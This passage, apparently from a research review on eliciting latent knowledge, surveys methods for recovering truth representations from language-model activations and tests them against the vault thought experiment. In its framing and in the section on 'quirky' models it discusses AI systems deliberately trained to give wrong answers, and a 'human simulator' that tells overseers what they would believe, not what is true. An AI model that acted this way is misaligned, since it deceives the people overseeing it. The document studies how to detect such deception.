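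Rajendran and colleagues refined the technique by giving more weight to training questions similar to the current one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, this raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the plain average and 25.8 per cent for a random direction. The refined version also disturbed the model's predictions more than any alternative. The gains are small, the model is old, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the direction encodes only truth.

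### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, work with pairs directly. They first called the paper *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. Each pair consists of two texts that differ in a few concepts, and the learner knows neither the concepts nor their number in a given pair. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, $z=Ac$, then the difference between the two activation vectors is

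$$\delta^z=A_V\,\delta^c_V,$$

where $V$ contains the concepts that change in at least some pairs. All other concepts cancel. The map $A_V$ therefore has to be invertible on its image only for the concepts in $V$, and there can't be more of these than the vector has dimensions.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, without a guarantee that the features match separate concepts. A sparse shift autoencoder does the same with differences. It trains a linear encoder $r$ and a linear decoder $q$, each with an added constant, to solve

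$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb E\,\lVert\delta^z-q(r(\delta^z))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\,\lVert r(\delta^z)\rVert_0\le\beta .$$

The expression $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries. The theorem sets $\beta$ to the true average number of changed concepts and takes the size of $V$ as known. In practice, the sum of absolute values replaces the count because the count has no useful gradient.

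Perfect reconstruction alone determines the concept changes up to a linear mixture, provided the changes span all the directions in $V$. The limit on non-zero entries then excludes the mixtures, because a coordinate that blends two concepts changes whenever either concept does. This step also requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the second and leave the first unchanged. When several concepts change together, the sizes of the changes must also vary continuously in every direction, so that no weighted sum of them is reliably zero. The data then identify every concept in $V$ up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is a steering vector, a direction that changes one concept when added to the activations.

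#### Why true and false are a difficult case

The second condition excludes changes that can take only finitely many values, as Joshi and colleagues point out in an appendix. This rules out changes in any concept that is either true or false. Suppose a model encodes whether the diamond is present as 0 or 1 along one direction, and whether the picture shows it as 0 or 1 along another. Of 100 pairs, 80 involve open thefts, 15 involve hidden thefts, and 5 involve a film of the empty pedestal while the diamond is untouched. Let the mismatch be the picture value minus the presence value. The table gives the number of coordinates that change in each kind of pair.

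| Kind of pair | Number | State and picture | State and mismatch | Picture and mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open theft | 80 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden theft | 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Film of the empty pedestal | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

All three representations reconstruct every difference perfectly and stay within the theorem's limit of 1.80, so the method can't distinguish between them (inference). If the developer doesn't know the true average and sets a stricter limit, only the other two remain, and the sparsest has no coordinate for the state.

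The condition also excludes a working gauge, for which the sparsest coordinates are again the level and the gauge's error (inference).

#### Results on language models

Joshi and colleagues used the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and repeated part of the study on a smaller model. They scored each method by the mean correlation between its learned coordinates and the concept labels. In the table, "correlated concepts" refers to a small artificial dataset of word pairs, and the linear probe is a classifier trained with labels.

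| Data | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs, correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering agreement with the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The theory predicts the large advantage on correlated concepts, but the two kinds of autoencoder are almost equal on truthfulness. The truth labels also don't distinguish what is true from what informed people believe, so a correlation of 0.76 with them doesn't show whether the coordinate responds to one, the other, or a blend.

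The natural-language tests meet the assumptions only loosely. They use existing benchmarks whose pairs contrast one behaviour at a time, so they hardly test whether the method can separate several unknown changes. Joshi and colleagues also gave the encoder as many dimensions as the activations instead of one per changing concept. In a separate check, extra dimensions substantially lowered the correlation with the true concepts, although they made steering more accurate. They call their evidence preliminary and leave large-scale evaluation to future work.

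### Concepts that change a model's behaviour

A third approach starts from the model's answers. Suppose a developer gives a model short biographies and asks whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The model answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on the person's gender. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain the resulting four classes of behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for such concepts without labels for either.

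They assume that the log-probability of each class is linear in the concepts, up to a normalising term. They also assume that for every concept there are two classes that only that concept separates. If the concept's value in a text from the first class is replaced with its value in a text from the second, the text must sometimes move to the second class. Replacing the value of any other single concept in the same way must never move the text there.

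The training objective has two matching parts. The encoder $\tau$ compresses the activations into a few coordinates that must predict the class. For classes $k$ and $l$, the method also guesses a change $\hat\delta_{kl}$ with one non-zero entry and searches for texts $x_k$ and $x_l$ that minimise

$$\lVert\tau(g(x_l))-\tau(g(x_k))-\hat\delta_{kl}\rVert^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the activation vector. The method thus finds its own approximate counterfactual pairs in unpaired data. The guesses must cover all the coordinates. Goyal and colleagues state that the first part identifies the concepts up to a linear mixture and a shift, and both parts together identify them up to order and scale.

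As stated, the second part seems too weak for continuous concepts. Suppose one class contains texts in which both concepts are negative, and another contains texts in which only the first is positive. The texts at $(-0.5,-2)$ and $(0.5,-1)$ differ by $(1,1)$, so if the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, only one of them changes. A similar pair exists for the other rotated coordinate, and the rotated model predicts the classes equally well. Requiring that *some* pair differs in one coordinate therefore doesn't exclude the rotated model. The method's good results would then depend on something in the training that the objective doesn't capture.

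Those results are fairly strong. On simulated data, the method's mean correlations with the true concepts were 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for baselines without the one-entry rule. The team then used real biographies but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour from gender and occupation, so that they knew the right answer. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the same network without the rule and 0.51 for features from a sparse autoencoder. The last test used the same model's tendency to refuse requests as the behaviour. The two learned coordinates looked like harmfulness and topic, but nobody knows the true concepts in that case.

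In the vault example, the method keeps only what affects the answers. A human simulator's answers depend on the evidence, so the encoder would tend to discard the state, which is the variable the owner wants (inference). The method could still help an owner who already has one candidate variable for the state and another for the evidence, and wants to know which one the answers depend on.

### A statement and its negation

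Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed pairs that anyone can produce in bulk: a statement and its negation. They look for a probe $p$, a simple function of the activations, that gives the two texts $x^+$ and $x^-$ opposite and confident scores. The probe minimises the average of

$$\big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),p(x^-)\big)^2 .$$

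The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs one half for every text. The hope was that only a probe that reads the model's own representation of what is true would keep both terms low for every pair.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved otherwise in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Take any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and let $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. Both terms are then zero. After a hidden theft, the claim that the diamond is in the vault and its negation could receive these scores:

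| Feature the probe follows | "It is in the vault" | "It is not in the vault" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What a person watching the camera believes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question has an even number of words | 0 or 1 | the opposite | 0 |
| Nothing, always one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For ten questions, $2^{10}=1{,}024$ assignments of answers have zero loss. Only two of these match the correct answers or their exact reverse.

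A real probe can use only features that its input contains in a suitable form, so it won't find all of these. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested probes on texts to which they had added a random word or a character's opinion about the answer. The probes often classified texts by the word or the opinion instead of the correct answer. A character's opinion is the kind of feature that a human simulator would report.

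The ambiguity arises for the same reason as in the theorems on pairs. Negating a sentence doesn't change the world or anyone's beliefs about it, so whether the claim is true and whether an observer accepts it flip together in every pair. More such pairs therefore can't separate the two (inference). Rajendran and colleagues included the consistency method in their steering test, where its direction gave 26.2 per cent accuracy, little more than a random direction did. That result doesn't show which feature the method had found.

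#### Models trained to give wrong answers

Separating truth from another feature requires texts in which the two do not coincide. Mallen and colleagues (2023) created such texts in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob.

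Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even where the model's output was wrong. The best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate true from false. On questions harder than those in its training data, it closed 75 per cent.

In the training prompts the model's output was correct, so the labels matched both the truth and the output. The labels therefore didn't guarantee that the probes would follow the truth in the new prompts, but they mostly did. This is encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues had trained the models on both kinds of answer, so both were useful for the models to represent. The prompts could also serve as pairs. If the same question appears once with each name, the correct answer stays the same while the output changes, as in the theorem about content and style (inference).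 A learner would still have to separate the answer from everything else the two prompts share, including the wording of the question.

### Stories in which a character doesn't see what happened

Later experiments use characters' beliefs, and they change activations as well as read them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied models that they had not fine-tuned. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Bob believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee" if the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and "unknown" if he can't.

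Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model, answered 92 per cent of questions correctly when the story stated who could see whom, and 95 per cent when it didn't. For each causal test, the team used 80 pairs of stories and only questions that the model answered correctly. They ran the model on both stories in a pair, copied chosen activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted.

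#### A pointer to the answer

In one test, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the correct answer is tea, which is mentioned first. The team copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original.

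| Layers from which the team copied | Answer in the original story | What the copied activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the drink mentioned first" |
| After 56 | tea | the drink itself |

Beer is not the correct answer to either story, so the middle layers hold a pointer to a place in the text, from which the model retrieves the word a few layers later. In this mechanism, which Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model stores one copy of a marker next to the information and carries another copy forward, and attention later matches the two.

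The theorems on linear concepts assume that a concept such as "the cup contains coffee" always adds the same vector to the activations, but at this token and in these layers, the same pointer stands for coffee in one story and for beer in another. A learner given only this token's activations in these layers can't recover the drink from the pointer, although the activations of all tokens together contain that information (inference). A similar problem arises with the Alignment Research Center's imagined predictor, which describes the world in a list of sentences.

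#### Changing who can see

A second test comes closer to separating fact from belief. Its two stories differ in whether one character can observe the other. Copying the activations of the sentences about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the contents of the container. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both sets of activations worked. The team proposes that two copies of a marker for visibility must match, so changing only one breaks the match. They haven't established exactly what information the match retrieves.

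The answer about a belief thus depends on a signal that one can change without changing the activations of the words "beer" and "coffee". In terms of the vault, changing this signal means intervening on what the observer sees while holding the state fixed.

In these stories a character either knows the contents of a container or has no belief about them. Prakash and colleagues also used BigToM, an existing set of stories in which characters can have false beliefs. When they exchanged the activations for visibility between a true-belief and a false-belief story, the answer switched to the other state named in the story, and the effect followed a similar pattern across layers. They call this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories don't allow all the necessary changes.

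Prakash and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to read different agents' beliefs from a model's activations, and that changing these representations changed the model's performance on belief questions. If one agent knows the facts and another doesn't, the probes for their beliefs must differ. But a probe for an agent's belief can also use information about the fact itself, since beliefs and facts usually agree.

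A test of separate representation would ask about the fact and the belief after the same intervention. The questions in the main experiments ask only what a character believes, never what the cup really contains. With separate variables, one would expect this pattern (inference):

| Copied from the other story | "What does Bob believe is in the cup?" | "What is in the cup?" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Bob could see | changes | stays |
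| A change of contents that Bob didn't see | stays | changes |

The published results support the entry in the top left. If the fact also changed in the top right, the edit would have altered the model's representation of the story's world, not just of Bob's view of it.

#### Which assumptions the experiment meets

The same network produces both runs, so the pairs come closer to meeting Brehmer and colleagues' requirement of fixed noise than any video could. But Prakash and colleagues don't rely on an identifiability theorem. They started with a hypothesis about the variables, knew the correct answer to every story and tested where the activations behaved as predicted. To find smaller subspaces for a variable, they trained a mask to produce the predicted output, which also requires knowing that output. A different set of variables might predict the same answers. Copying whole activation vectors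 can also change several variables at once, so it isn't a perfect intervention on a single variable.

### From a character in a story to a human overseer

A story character, like the owner of the vault, sees only part of what happens, so a model that predicts what either would say needs to keep track of what they could observe. Unlike the vault, stories provide cases in which state and evidence differ and the correct answer to both questions is certain.

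That certainty comes from the simplicity of the stories. A person who reads about Bob and Carla knows everything the model knows, but the owner of the vault doesn't. The story also states who can see what, whereas in the vault the model would have to work out for itself that a film has fooled the owner. Even with short stories, none of the three models Prakash and colleagues studied consistently solved the version with statements about visibility when the story had a third character, container and drink.

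The instructions also tell the model to answer from the character's point of view. A human simulator, by contrast, gives the observer's belief when asked about the *fact*, because training rewarded answers that the observer accepted. The stories involve no such reward, so they can show that a model is able to represent somebody's limited view, but not that it would substitute that view for its own. The quirky models are closer to a human simulator because their training did reward wrong answers, although a name in the prompt indicated when to give them.

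The overseer may not appear in the text, and the model might encode the beliefs of the people who grade it differently from those of a character it has just read about. The subspaces that held the same kind of information in the two sets of stories differed significantly, which is some evidence that such differences occur. A developer who found a direction for Bob's belief in one set couldn't assume that it would work in the other, let alone for an overseer.
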